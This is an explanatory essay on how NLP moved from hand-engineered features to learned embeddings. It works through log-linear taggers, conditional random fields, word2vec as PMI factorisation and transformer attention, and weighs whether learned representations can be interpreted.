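# Hand-Engineered Features, Learned Representations, and Whether Language Can Be Written Down as Rules

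## The question and the terms it needs

Natural language processing is the branch of computer science that builds systems to handle human language, such as by translating it, sorting it, searching it or answering questions in it. Computers calculate with numbers, so every such system must turn text into numbers. For decades engineers designed much of that step by hand, choosing which properties of a text to measure. In current systems, the encoding is learned by a neural network, a program whose internal settings an algorithm adjusts to fit data. A common explanation for the change is that nobody can write down all the rules of a language. Some people conclude from this that the learned encodings are beyond human understanding. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "all the rules" and "understanding" mean.

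Take the sentence *Who wrote "The Origin of Species"?* An engineer building a question-answering system in the older style might record these facts about it:

- The first word is "who": yes.
- The sentence contains a title in quotation marks: yes.
- The word before the title is "wrote": yes.
- Number of words: six.

Each line is an *input feature*, a property of the text that a person chose to measure and give to the model. Anyone can guess why the engineer wanted each feature. A question that starts with "who" probably calls for a person's name, and "wrote" before a title suggests an author.

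A current system receives the same sentence in another form. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) trace this question through a model in their widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. The system first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match whole words, while a twelve-word German title in the same chapter becomes 27 tokens. Each token has an index number that only identifies it in the model's vocabulary, and the question about Darwin's book becomes 15179, 11955, 392, 976, 54336, 328, 104807, 69029. The system then replaces each index number with a list of perhaps 768 numbers, so the eight tokens become more than six thousand numbers, none of which a person chose.

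A list of numbers like this is a *vector*. The embeddings chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) builds one for "cherry" by counting how often "a", "computer" and "pie" occur near it in a tiny sample of text. The counts are 1, 0 and 1, so the vector is [1, 0, 1], and each position corresponds to a known word. The positions of vectors inside a neural network have no such labels. One 50-number example in the textbook begins 0.2638, −0.3183, −1.095. A vector of this second kind is a *learned representation*, the list of numbers by which a trained network encodes a piece of text. Researchers also call it an *embedding* because they picture the numbers as coordinates that place the word at a point in a space of many dimensions. Words with related meanings, such as "sweet", "honey" and "candy", tend to lie close together in that space.

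### Classifiers, weights and training

A *classifier* is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam. One way to build a classifier is to write its decisions as rules. Jurafsky and Martin, in the 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of calling a film review positive if "love" appears without "don't" before it. They warn that such rules are fragile because data change over time and the properties that matter interact in ways that people find hard to anticipate.

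The more usual method keeps the hand-chosen properties and lets data determine how much each one counts. The number that expresses how much a property counts, and in which direction, is its *weight*. The textbook's worked example is a short review that calls a film hokey and its writing second-rate, then admits to having enjoyed it. The classifier measures six properties, multiplies each by its weight and adds up the results:

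| Property of the review | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words on a list of positive words | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Words on a list of negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| Contains "no" (1 if yes) | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| First- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Contains "!" (1 if yes) | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the review's length | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |

The products sum to about 0.73. The classifier adds a constant of 0.1, which gives a score *z* of 0.833. It then converts the score into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result is 0.70, so the review is probably positive.

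*Training* is the process that sets the weights. Here it starts with reviews that people have labelled positive or negative. An algorithm adjusts the weights bit by bit so that the classifier's probabilities move closer to those labels. A person chose the features beforehand, so training only determines how much weight each one gets.

### Neural networks and language models

A *neural network* repeats that small calculation many times. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as a series of such classifiers stacked together. Each unit receives a vector, multiplies the values by its own weights and produces a single number, which becomes an input to units in the next layer. A unit between the input and the final output is a *neuron*. The word goes back to a simplified model of the brain cell from the 1940s, though modern networks for language no longer take much from biology.

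Stacking neurons in layers makes it harder to know what each number means. In the table above, the 3 in the first row counts positive words because somebody decided that it should. A neuron two layers up computes its number from the outputs of other neurons, and nobody specified what it should measure. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, an essay on "black box" algorithms, Demichelis (2026) gives the example of neuron 456, which produces the number 0.42, and says no one can know what that number means.

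A *language model* is a system trained to assign a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. This too is classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a class. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's illustrations, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". After the question about *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and then "Darwin" once "Charles" has been added. The system writes whole answers by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation.

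The initial training of a language model requires no labeled texts, because each text already contains the correct next words. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes the procedure. The network's *parameters* (its weights, together with constants like the 0.1 above) begin as random values. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. This cycle repeats trillions of times. Embeddings are learned in the same process, since they are among the parameters. The review classifier had seven parameters, while Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model, has 405 billion and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

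### Grammar, in two senses

Linguists use "grammar" to mean a description of the sentences that speakers accept. Most people use it to mean the recommendations about good usage found in schoolbooks. A strict teacher might object to *Who did you give it to?* because it ends in a preposition, but English speakers accept it without hesitation.

The formal version of this idea comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. As Portelance and Jasbi (2025), in *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics*, explain, Chomsky treated a language as a possibly infinite set of sentences, each of finite length, and a grammar as a device that generates all the grammatical sentences and none of the ungrammatical ones. A toy example takes five lines:

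- A sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.
- A verb phrase is a verb followed by a noun phrase.
- A noun phrase is "the" followed by a noun.
- "Dog" and "cat" are nouns.
- "Chased" and "saw" are verbs.

This grammar generates eight sentences, including *the dog chased the cat*, and excludes *dog the chased cat the*. Adding one rule, which allows a noun phrase to consist of "the", a noun, "that" and a verb phrase, makes the set infinite. It now includes sentences such as *the dog that chased the cat saw the dog*. So having infinitely many sentences does not by itself prevent a language from being covered by a short list of rules.

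Each line is a *rule* in the strict sense of an explicit statement about a category that applies to every member. The third line, for example, treats rare and common nouns the same way. Grammars of this type also assign structure. Portelance and Jasbi use the phrase "pancakes or bacon and eggs", which can offer a choice between pancakes alone and bacon with eggs, or can offer eggs with either pancakes or bacon. A grammar that groups words into phrases can represent both meanings as different groupings of the same string, which a grammar that only places words in a row cannot do.

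A grammar of this kind therefore determines whether a sentence belongs to the language, while a language model estimates how likely the sentence is. Chomsky illustrated the difference with *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*, which is nonsensical but grammatical, and the same words in reverse order, which are both nonsensical and ungrammatical. A program in 1957 that only counted word sequences would have rated both strings equally improbable. Linguists still argue about whether modern language models, which do much more than count, capture the difference between the improbable and the ungrammatical.

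### The argument

Researchers noticed early that learned representations are harder to interpret than engineered ones. *INFODENS* (2018), a paper by Taie, Rubino and van Genabith on software for combining the two approaches, says engineered representations are more interpretable because they draw on some linguistic understanding. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) gives a reason based on how the systems are built. Older systems passed text through a chain of separate modules, such as one that split it into sentences and another that tagged parts of speech. A single network trained from input to output replaced the chain, so engineers could no longer inspect the familiar intermediate results that the modules produced.

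Those are claims about difficulty. A stronger claim starts from the nature of language and ends in impossibility. It runs in four steps:

1. No one can write a complete set of rules for a natural language.
2. A model that handles language well must therefore hold regularities that no rule set captures.
3. What people cannot state as rules, they cannot interpret.
4. So learned representations are intrinsically non-interpretable.

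Demichelis comes closest to stating the whole chain in print. Demichelis argues that engineers turned to deep learning (neural networks with many layers) because listing the rules of language was impracticable "if not impossible". The resulting systems learned usage from examples, as children do in Ludwig Wittgenstein's account of "language games", and Demichelis calls looking for rules behind them "nonsensical". The essay differs from the four steps as worded above in two ways. First, the rules Demichelis has in mind mostly concern how words apply to things, such as when to call an animal a cat, and only indirectly how sentences are built. Second, Demichelis rules out *explainability*, meaning a complete and unambiguous account, but considers partial interpretation possible, and even morally required when a system may discriminate against people.

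Others have reached the fourth step by a different argument. Communications of the ACM's *Explainable AI (XAI)* holds that no one can find meanings in a network's hidden layers, because its numbers "on their own mean nothing that can be conceptually explained". This argument relies on Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 critique of neural networks, according to which such networks lack symbols with a proper syntax and semantics. It would apply even if someone wrote a perfect grammar of English.

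Every step of the argument is ambiguous. In the first step, "no one can write" may mean that nobody has managed it so far, that it would take more labour than anyone could put in, or that no such finite set of rules exists. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the field gave up designing features by hand because of the human effort involved, which supports only the second reading. "Complete" is also ambiguous, since a complete set of rules might have to cover which strings are sentences, what structure they have, or how people use them.

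The second step could mean that no one has yet written rules that describe the regularities, or that no one could. Portelance and Jasbi lean against both readings, comparing a network's embeddings to bundles of linguistic properties and its weights to higher-order grammatical rules for combining them. The third step depends on whether an interpretation must take the form of rules, and whether it must cover a whole model or can cover just one part.

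The word "intrinsically" matters in the fourth because it places the obstacle in the representations themselves, so that better tools or more time would not help. The weaker claim can sound much like this stronger one. *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (2018), for example, calls ordinary word vectors "virtually uninterpretable" because their individual dimensions carry no explicit information, yet it aims to make such vectors interpretable. An argument like this is valid only if each term keeps the same meaning from the step that introduces it to the conclusion.

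"Interpretable" also has several senses, some much more demanding than others. To start with a modest one, a part of a model is interpretable if a person can say what it does and check the claim. The first weight in the review classifier easily meets this definition. It raises the score by 2.5 for every word on the positive list, and anyone with a calculator can check this by replacing a neutral word in the review with "wonderful", assuming the list includes it. The score should go from 0.833 to 3.333 and the probability from 0.70 to 0.97.

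Researchers can run the same sort of check on a neural network. They can read every parameter and record what every neuron produces for a given sentence. As Quanta Magazine points out, those numbers "don't add up to an explanation", but researchers can also change a neuron's output and see what happens to the model's answer. Before they can test a claim about neuron 456, however, somebody has to propose what its output of 0.42 stands for.

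## How hand-engineered features work

The film-review classifier had six hand-chosen input features. Most working systems had hundreds of thousands, too many to write down one at a time, so engineers generated them from a short list of patterns.

Part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, shows how they did it. Ambiguity makes the task hard. Jurafsky and Martin report that in two standard collections of English, only 14 to 15% of distinct words can take more than one tag, but those words are so common that they make up 55 to 67% of running text. "Back", for example, can take six different tags. A program that ignores context and gives every word its most frequent tag is right about 92% of the time. People are right about 97% of the time, so the work goes into closing that five-point gap.

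### From templates to a vector

"Leaves" can be the plural of "leaf" or a form of "leave", and the word before it is a good clue to which is meant. An engineer could write a separate input feature for each possible previous word, such as "the previous word is 'she'" and "the previous word is 'the'". With a *feature template*, the engineer writes "the previous word is X" once, and a program creates an input feature for every word it finds in that position in the training text.

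Each input feature then gets a fixed place in a long vector. To describe "leaves" in *She leaves early*, the program writes 1 in the place of each feature that is true of the word and 0 everywhere else. "The previous word is 'she'" gets a 1, and the thousands of other features from the same template get a 0, since only one word can come directly before "leaves".

Vectors for whole documents also consist almost entirely of zeros. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) lists figures for 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online forum posts sorted by topic. Each post's vector has 97,401 places, but a post averages about 96 words, so roughly 99.9% of the places in a typical post's vector are zero.

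### From a vector to a probability

The review classifier chose between two classes and needed one weight per input feature. A tagger chooses among many, so it has a separate weight for each combination of feature and tag. Write f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on for the values of the input features in context x, and w₁(y), w₂(y) and so on for their weights for tag y. The score of the tag is the weighted sum:

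z(y) = w₁(y)·f₁(x) + w₂(y)·f₂(x) + … + wₙ(y)·fₙ(x)

Scores can be negative, and they do not add up to 1. The model turns them into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total over all tags:

P(y | x) = e^z(y) / Σₖ e^z(k)

This is called the *log-linear model* because taking the logarithm of both sides leaves the weighted sum minus a quantity that is the same for every tag.

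Suppose a tiny tagger has two tags and two input features, with these invented weights:

| | Verb | Noun |
|---|---|---|
| Previous word is "she" | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Word ends in "-s" | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Score for "leaves" in *She leaves early* | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| *e* to the power of the score | 9.97 | 0.82 |
| Probability | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Without "she" in front, only the second row counts. The scores become 0.3 and 0.8, and the probability of a verb drops to 0.38.

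A real model learns its weights from text that people have already tagged. Jurafsky and Martin derive the rule for each training step, which subtracts the model's probability for a tag from the correct answer (1 for the right tag, 0 for any other), multiplies the difference by the feature's value and a small step size, and adds the result to the weight. If *She leaves early* is in the training text with "leaves" tagged as a verb, the model's probability for the verb tag was about 0.076 too low. With a step size of 0.1, both verb weights rise by 0.0076 and both noun weights fall by the same amount. The weights of features with the value 0 don't change. For this type of model, any local minimum of the error is also a global minimum, so small enough steps lead towards the best fit from any starting point. This isn't guaranteed for networks with several layers.

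Researchers in the 1990s usually called the method *maximum entropy* modelling, because the same formula can be derived by maximizing entropy. Suppose "previous word is 'she', tag is verb" occurs 500 times in the training text. One can require the model's probabilities to predict 500 occurrences too, and do the same for every other pairing of feature and tag. Many probability distributions meet all these conditions. The log-linear model with the best-fitting weights is the one with the highest entropy, which means it assumes as little as possible about anything the features do not cover.

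### The standard kit

For about two decades, much of the work in language processing was choosing feature templates. That work has mostly ended. The August 2026 release of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook puts tagging and parsing in the third volume, after two volumes on large language models and the tools around them. Simple hand-engineered features are still used in text classification, where they take little compute to run.

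The simplest features are word counts, which discard word order. An *n-gram* keeps a little of it by treating n neighbouring words as a unit, so "not good" becomes a separate feature from "not" and "good".

In raw word counts, "the" outnumbers every informative word. *TF-IDF*, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, corrects for this by multiplying two numbers. The first is the word's share of the document. The second is commonly the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word, so it shrinks as the word appears in more documents. If "the" appears in all 10,000 posts in a forum collection, its second number is the logarithm of 1, which is 0, so its TF-IDF value is also 0. "Carburettor" might appear in ten posts, which makes its second number the base-10 logarithm of 1,000, or 3. If the word makes up 2% of a post, its TF-IDF value there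 is 0.02 × 3 = 0.06.

Other templates test parts of the word itself, such as suffixes, capital letters, digits and hyphens. Engineers also compiled lists of words, such as first names, abbreviations or words of praise. Jurafsky and Martin show how to combine such clues to decide whether a full stop ends a sentence. A lower-case word before the stop suggests that it does, while a word on the abbreviation list suggests that it doesn't. "St." after a capitalised word is probably part of a street name, and using that clue requires a separate feature that tests for both "St." and the capitalised word before it.

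The most elaborate features describe grammar. *LinguaSynth*, a news classifier by Zhang and Mo (2025), includes 45 numbers for the share of each part of speech in a document and nine for the share of each type of name, such as names of people or organisations. It also records pairs of neighbouring part-of-speech tags. In political posts, for example, a proper noun often comes directly before a verb, as in "Congress debates".

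### Two taggers in detail

The best-documented early system of this kind is the tagger that Ratnaparkhi, in *A Maximum Entropy Model for Part-Of-Speech Tagging* (1996), trained on about 960,000 words of the *Wall Street Journal*. It has a dozen templates. One of Ratnaparkhi's examples is the phrase "the stories about well-heeled communities and developers", and for the word "well-heeled" the templates generate these input features:

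| Template | What it generates |
|---|---|
| Previous word; the word before that | "about"; "stories" |
| Next word; the word after that | "communities"; "and" |
| Previous tag | preposition |
| Previous two tags together | plural noun, preposition |
| First one to four letters | w, we, wel, well |
| Last one to four letters | d, ed, led, eled |
| Contains a hyphen | yes |

That makes fifteen features for one word. The spelling templates apply only to words that occur fewer than five times in the training text, such as "well-heeled", which occurs three times, on the theory that rare words resemble the unknown words the tagger will have to tag later. For a common word such as "about", the tagger uses the word itself instead. It also discards nearly every feature that occurs fewer than ten times, because a weight based on so few examples would be unreliable. Ratnaparkhi chose both thresholds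 by looking at the data.

Two of the templates refer to earlier tags. New text has no tags, so the tagger has to use its own predictions, and one wrong tag can lead to another. To limit these errors, it keeps the five most probable tag sequences as it moves through the sentence and chooses one at the end. On text it had not seen, it correctly tagged 96.63% of all words and 85.56% of the words not in the training data.

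Choosing tags one position at a time also has a subtler flaw. *Conditional Random Fields* (Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira, 2001) illustrates it with a model that reads the letters r, i, b and has to decide between "rib" and "rob". Both words start with r, so after one letter the model splits its probability about equally between two paths. Each path has only one possible next step, and the probabilities of the next steps must add up to 1, so that step receives all of the path's probability whatever the next letter is. Reading the i therefore doesn't help the model choose "rib". The paper lists Ratnaparkhi's tagger among the systems vulnerable to this problem.

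Their remedy, the *conditional random field*, keeps the weighted sum but applies it to the whole sequence. For each possible sequence of tags, it adds up the scores of every tag and every pair of neighbouring tags, and only then converts the totals into probabilities. A bad match anywhere therefore lowers the score of the whole sequence. In a simulation of the rib-and-rob problem with random noise, the step-by-step model had an error rate of 42% and the conditional random field 4.6%.

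In the same paper, Lafferty and colleagues tested how much a few hand-chosen features could help on real text. Their first version of the conditional random field used only two templates, one pairing each word with a tag and the other pairing neighbouring tags. They then added spelling features: whether a word starts with a digit or a capital, contains a hyphen, or ends in one of nine suffixes, including "-ing", "-ly" and "-tion". The error rate fell from 5.55% to 4.27% across all words, and by about half, from 48.05% to 23.76%, for words absent from the training text.

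### One tool feeds the next

Taggers usually supplied input features to other programs, which passed their own results to later ones. Monroe and Bestvater (2021) give the usual order in their lecture slides, *NLP pipelines and core NLP tasks*. One program splits the text into words and sentences, and another reduces the words to base forms. Later programs tag parts of speech and identify the names of people, places and organisations. A parser then works out which words depend on which. A question-answering system might use these results in a feature such as "the subject of 'wrote' is a person".

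Engineers can inspect the output of each stage, but a mistake in one still passes to the next. "Washington" can be a person, a city, a government or a sports team, and if the name-finder chooses wrongly, the question-answering system receives a false fact that looks like a true one. Similarly, if an earlier stage marks "leaves" as a noun in *She leaves early*, the parser receives a sentence without a verb.

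Small error rates add up quickly. Ratnaparkhi's tagger got 96.63% of words right but only 47.51% of sentences entirely right, because the test sentences averaged about 24 words and a single wrong tag was enough to spoil a sentence. A parser would have received more than half of the sentences with at least one wrong tag. Errors also add up across stages. If five tools each handle 97% of sentences perfectly and their errors are independent, all five handle only about 86% of sentences perfectly.

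### Where the method runs out

Templates are easy to write, and a few can produce millions of features. Twenty templates that each range over a vocabulary of 50,000 words give a million input features and, with 45 possible tags, up to 45 million weights. A template over pairs of words gives far more, since 50,000 words form 2.5 billion possible pairs. Programs keep the numbers manageable by creating only the features that occur in the training text. As a result, a word or pair that never occurred there has no weight, and ordinary language always contains many of those.

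Evidence about one word also doesn't carry over to another. "Film" and "movie" have separate positions in the vector and are as unrelated as "film" and "Tuesday". If every training review uses "film", seeing "a dreadful film" helps the classifier with "a dreadful movie" only through the word "dreadful". Zhang and Mo criticize TF-IDF for the same reason, with examples that include "GPU" and "graphics card". A designer can add a list of synonyms compiled by hand.

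Combinations of features are a deeper problem, because a weighted sum treats each feature separately. Suppose a classifier checks whether a phrase contains "good", "bad" and "not". It adds the weights of the words it finds (g, b and n) to a constant c, and rates the phrase positive if the total is above zero and negative if it is below. To rate "good" and "not bad" as positive, c + g and c + n + b must both be above zero, and so must their sum, 2c + n + g + b. To rate "bad" and "not good" as negative, c + b and c + n + g must both be below zero, and so must their sum, which is also 2c + n + g + b. No number is both above and below zero, so no weights work, however the classifier is trained.

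The solution is to add a feature for the combination itself, such as the two-word sequence "not bad". Jurafsky and Martin note that people have to design these combinations by hand in a log-linear model. A million input features form about 500 billion pairs, and the designer has to guess which matter.

Ratnaparkhi's paper describes an example of such guessing. Ratnaparkhi found the words that the tagger most often got wrong and added features for 29 of them. These features combined the word with its surroundings, for instance "the word is 'about' and the previous two tags are determiner and plural noun". Accuracy on the development data rose only from 96.43% to 96.49%. Errors on "that" fell from 246 to 207, but errors on "about" rose from 110 to 120.

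Ratnaparkhi then plotted the tags that annotators had given "about" across the newspaper articles. The mix of prepositions and adverbs changed exactly where one annotator had taken over from another. Some of the errors that seemed to call for a new feature came from annotators disagreeing over how to tag the word. When Ratnaparkhi trained and tested on a single annotator's work, the special features helped slightly more, raising accuracy from 97.04% to 97.13%.

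### What the weights reveal

The usual argument for these models is that they are transparent. Jurafsky and Martin recommend looking at the size of a feature's weight to understand why a classifier made a decision, and Zhang and Mo promise "full interpretability" on the same grounds. The argument is strong for a single decision. Ratnaparkhi's tagger has a huge number of weights, but only fifteen input features are active for "well-heeled". To see why the tagger chose "adjective" over "noun", a reader can add up the weights of those features for each tag and compare the totals, which is the full calculation the model made.

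Reading one weight by itself is much less reliable. In the "leaves" example, "ends in '-s'" is evidence against a verb, even though its weight for verb is 0.3, because its weight for noun is 0.8. Removing the feature raises the probability of a verb from 0.92 to 0.95. Only the differences between tags matter, so adding 5 to both weights in a row would leave every probability unchanged.

A feature's effect on the score also depends on its units. In the review classifier, an exclamation mark had a weight of 2.0, while the logarithm of the review's length had a weight of only 0.7. Length still added 2.93 to the sample review's score, more than the 2.0 an exclamation mark could add.

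Overlapping features cause a more serious problem. Jurafsky and Martin point out that if a designer includes the same feature twice, training divides the weight between the copies. A weight of 2.5 could become 1.25 and 1.25, 2.4 and 0.1, or 10 and −7.5, and the predictions would be identical. Training methods often penalise large weights, and some penalties favour the even split, but the split is then a result of the penalty and not evidence about language. Exact copies are rare, but many text features are near-copies of each other. For example, "ends in '-ing'" and "ends in '-ng'" are true of almost the same words.

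A feature can have a large weight even if it has no connection to the answer. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example in which one measurement is the signal plus interference, x₁ = s + d, and another is the interference alone, x₂ = d. The best model subtracts the second from the first, so their weights are 1 and −1. On its own, x₂ carries no information about the signal, even though the size of its weight makes it look as important as x₁.

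Statisticians call x₂ a *suppressor variable*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a medical case in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model gives age a weight to correct for this. The same could easily happen with film reviews. Longer reviews tend to contain more words of praise because of their length, so a classifier that counts praise may do better if it subtracts something for length. Someone who reads the negative weight may conclude that disappointed people write longer reviews, even though length and verdict are unrelated.

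*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that such cases refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. This holds if interpreting a weight means learning how the feature relates to the answer in the world, which is often what people want from it. It goes too far if interpreting a model means knowing what it computes, because the weight of −1 describes exactly how the model uses x₂.

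*LinguaSynth* is small by current standards, but it sorts posts into 20 categories using about 22,000 input features, so it needs roughly 440,000 weights. Nobody can keep that many named weights in mind or predict how they will combine on a new text. A common training penalty shortens the list by setting many weights to exactly zero, but when two features are nearly the same, it may keep one and drop the other for no reason that matters to a human reader.

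Some of those 22,000 features have no meaningful names. Zhang and Mo compress the pairs of neighbouring tags into about 1,500 blended numbers and add 600 more from two sets of learned embeddings. They acknowledge that the embedding features are less directly interpretable than word counts. The weight on the 212th number of an embedding is as easy to look up as the weight on "carburettor", but it is harder to interpret because the number has no label.

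## How text models learn their own representations

Training sets the numbers in an embedding. They become useful because words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, a regularity linguists had noticed decades before anyone could use it to train neural networks.

### Words and their neighbours

In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that words found in similar contexts have similar meanings, an idea now called the *distributional hypothesis*. "Film" and "movie" both turn up near "watched", "director" and "sequel", while "Tuesday" mostly doesn't. A program can count these neighbours without any information about cinema, then give similar vectors to words with similar neighbours. Unlike hand-built vectors, these let a classifier apply what it learns from "a dreadful film" to "a dreadful movie".

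*Word2vec*, a program that Google researchers released in 2013, made the idea practical for very large collections of text. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes two versions. One predicts a word from the words around it, and the other, *skip-gram*, predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. Later that year, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) introduced *negative sampling*, a way to train skip-gram with less computation.

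In this version every word has two vectors, one for when it is the middle word and one for when it is a neighbour. All of them start as random numbers. The program goes through the text one pair of neighbouring words at a time. For each pair it computes the *dot product* of the middle word's vector and the neighbour's vector, by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. The logistic function turns this into a probability that the pair is real. The program then does the same with a few random "noise" words in place of the real neighbour. The correct answer is 1 for the real pair and 0 for each noise pair.

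Suppose the vectors have two numbers each, with "film" at [0.5, 0.1] and "watched" at [0.2, 0.4]. The dot product is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.14, which gives a probability of 0.535. The pair is real, so the probability should be 1, and it is 0.465 too low. The program multiplies the "watched" vector by 0.465 and by a step size of, say, 0.1, then adds the result to "film". This moves "film" to about [0.509, 0.119]. The program also adds a small multiple of the old "film" vector to "watched". For a noise word, it subtracts. Without noise words, the program could get every answer right by making all the dot products very large.

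The log-linear tagger learned from the same kind of correction, but its input features had fixed values, and training changed only the weights. In word2vec, each vector acts as the weights for the other, and training changes both. "Movie" also occurs near "watched", so its vector receives many of the same additions as the vector for "film" and ends up pointing in a similar direction, although the program never compares "movie" with "film".

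### A compressed table of counts

In 2014 Levy and Goldberg worked out what this training approximates, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*. Suppose a text yields a million pairs of neighbouring words. "Film" is the middle word in 2,000 of them and "watched" is the neighbour in 1,000. By chance, the two would occur together about twice. If they occur together 40 times, that is 20 times the chance level. The natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0, is the pair's *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI. PMI is zero for words that occur together as often as chance predicts and negative for words that do so less often.

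Now suppose training uses five noise words for each real neighbour. "Watched" will then come up as a noise word for "film" about ten times. That makes 50 pairings in total, 40 of them real, so the best probability the program can give is 0.8. The logistic function produces 0.8 from a dot product of 1.39, which is the PMI of 3.0 minus the logarithm of 5. Levy and Goldberg derive the same result for every pair:

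w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Here w is the vector of the middle word, c is the vector of the neighbour and k is the number of noise words per real pair. The shifted PMI values would fill a huge table with a row for every word and a column for every neighbour. *Factorising* this table means replacing it with two sets of vectors whose dot products reproduce the values in its cells. Word2vec does this implicitly, since it never builds the table.

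The equation holds exactly only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce every cell, and in practice they are far too short. Levy and Goldberg's copy of English Wikipedia has a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so the table would have about 36 billion cells. Two sets of 500-number vectors contain only about 190 million numbers, so they must lose a lot of detail. Training preserves the cells for frequent pairs most accurately. Levy and Goldberg also say they know of no formal proof that the method brings similar words together, although people use it for this.

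Analogy puzzles tested whether the network had found anything that was not already in the counts. Word2vec was known for solving puzzles such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" by arithmetic. It subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", adds the vector for "woman", and finds the nearest other word, which is "queen". Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, tried the same puzzles on vectors made directly from counts. Each vector had about 758,000 entries, one for every word in each of four positions (the two before and the two after), and each entry held the PMI, with negative values set to zero.

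At first the count vectors did much worse than word2vec, solving 29% of a set of grammatical puzzles against 54%, and 45% of a mixed set against 63%. Levy and Goldberg then showed that the arithmetic amounts to adding two similarities and subtracting a third, so one large similarity can outweigh the others. For the word that is to Baghdad as England is to London, the arithmetic gave "Mosul" with both kinds of vectors. "Mosul" is very similar to "Baghdad" but isn't a country. Multiplying the two wanted similarities and dividing by the unwanted one gave "Iraq". With this scoring, the count vectors solved 57% of the grammatical puzzles, against 59% for word2vec, and 68% of the mixed ones, against 67%.

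Levy and Goldberg concluded that the embedding process preserves patterns already in the counts and is "not discovering novel patterns." Analogy puzzles are a narrow test, and counts did better on capital cities while learned vectors did better on past tenses. Still, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) supported the conclusion in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. Without using a neural network, they built a table for 10,000 words from Wikipedia, using a measure close to PMI that always stays between −2 and 2, and compressed it with standard linear algebra. The whole process takes about ten minutes on one graphics card. The vectors solved 66.3% of the analogies, against 68.0% for word2vec. Compressing a table of ordinary PMI values the same way gave only 8.4%, because pairs that rarely or never occur have extreme values and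 take up most of the capacity.

So word2vec's vectors are counts in compressed form, and a person can read the uncompressed counts. In Levy and Goldberg's count vectors, the strongest entries for "king" include the names of monarchs, such as "Tut". When they multiplied the vectors for "yen" and "ruble" position by position, the largest results belonged to words such as "devalue" and "banknote".

The 212th number in such an embedding is hard to interpret because word2vec's training depends only on dot products. Rotating the space would change the numbers in every vector but leave every dot product the same, so no single position has special status. Directions in the space can be easier to interpret. Karkada and colleagues ranked directions by how much word2vec's vectors vary along them. The words nearest to the top three concerned people's names, government and geography, while those nearest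 to the hundredth had no obvious theme.

Compression loses detail, but it can also fill gaps in the data. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that embeddings of the months form a circle in calendar order, because months close together in the year co-occur more often. The circle remained even when the researchers set the co-occurrence count for every pair of months to the chance level. "Ski" still occurred more often with "December" than with "August", and enough other words were seasonal to put the months back in order. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, could not restore the order.

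### Why one vector per word is not enough

The month of May didn't fit the circle because "may" is also a verb, and a static embedding mixes the contexts of both uses into one vector. Karkada and colleagues therefore left it out when they calculated the circle's axes. "Bank" also has a single vector for the sides of rivers and places that hold money. Word order and fixed phrases cause problems too. Mikolov and colleagues point out that the meaning of *Boston Globe*, a newspaper, is not a natural combination of the meanings of "Boston" and "globe". They gave common phrases their own vectors, but nobody can do that for every sentence.

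A *contextual* embedding solves this because it depends on the surrounding text. Current language models compute such embeddings with a *transformer*, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Its central operation is *attention*, which updates a token's vector with information from other tokens.

For each token, the network multiplies the current vector by three tables of learned weights. This produces three new vectors: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To update "bank", the network compares the query of "bank" with the key of every token it may use, including "bank" itself. The better the match, the more of that token's value goes into the result. In the usual notation, with the queries, keys and values stacked in tables Q, K and V:

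Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

QKᵀ contains the dot products of all queries with all keys, and dₖ is the number of entries in a key. The *softmax*, the same formula that turned the tagger's scores into probabilities, makes the weights for each token add up to 1. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores moderate. Vectors with many entries tend to have large dot products, which would push the weights so close to 0 or 1 that training could hardly adjust them.

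Take the phrase "river bank", with keys of four numbers and invented dot products:

| | "river" | "bank" |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product with the query of "bank" | 4 | 0 |
| Score, after dividing by √4 | 2 | 0 |
| *e* to the power of the score | 7.39 | 1 |
| Weight | 0.88 | 0.12 |

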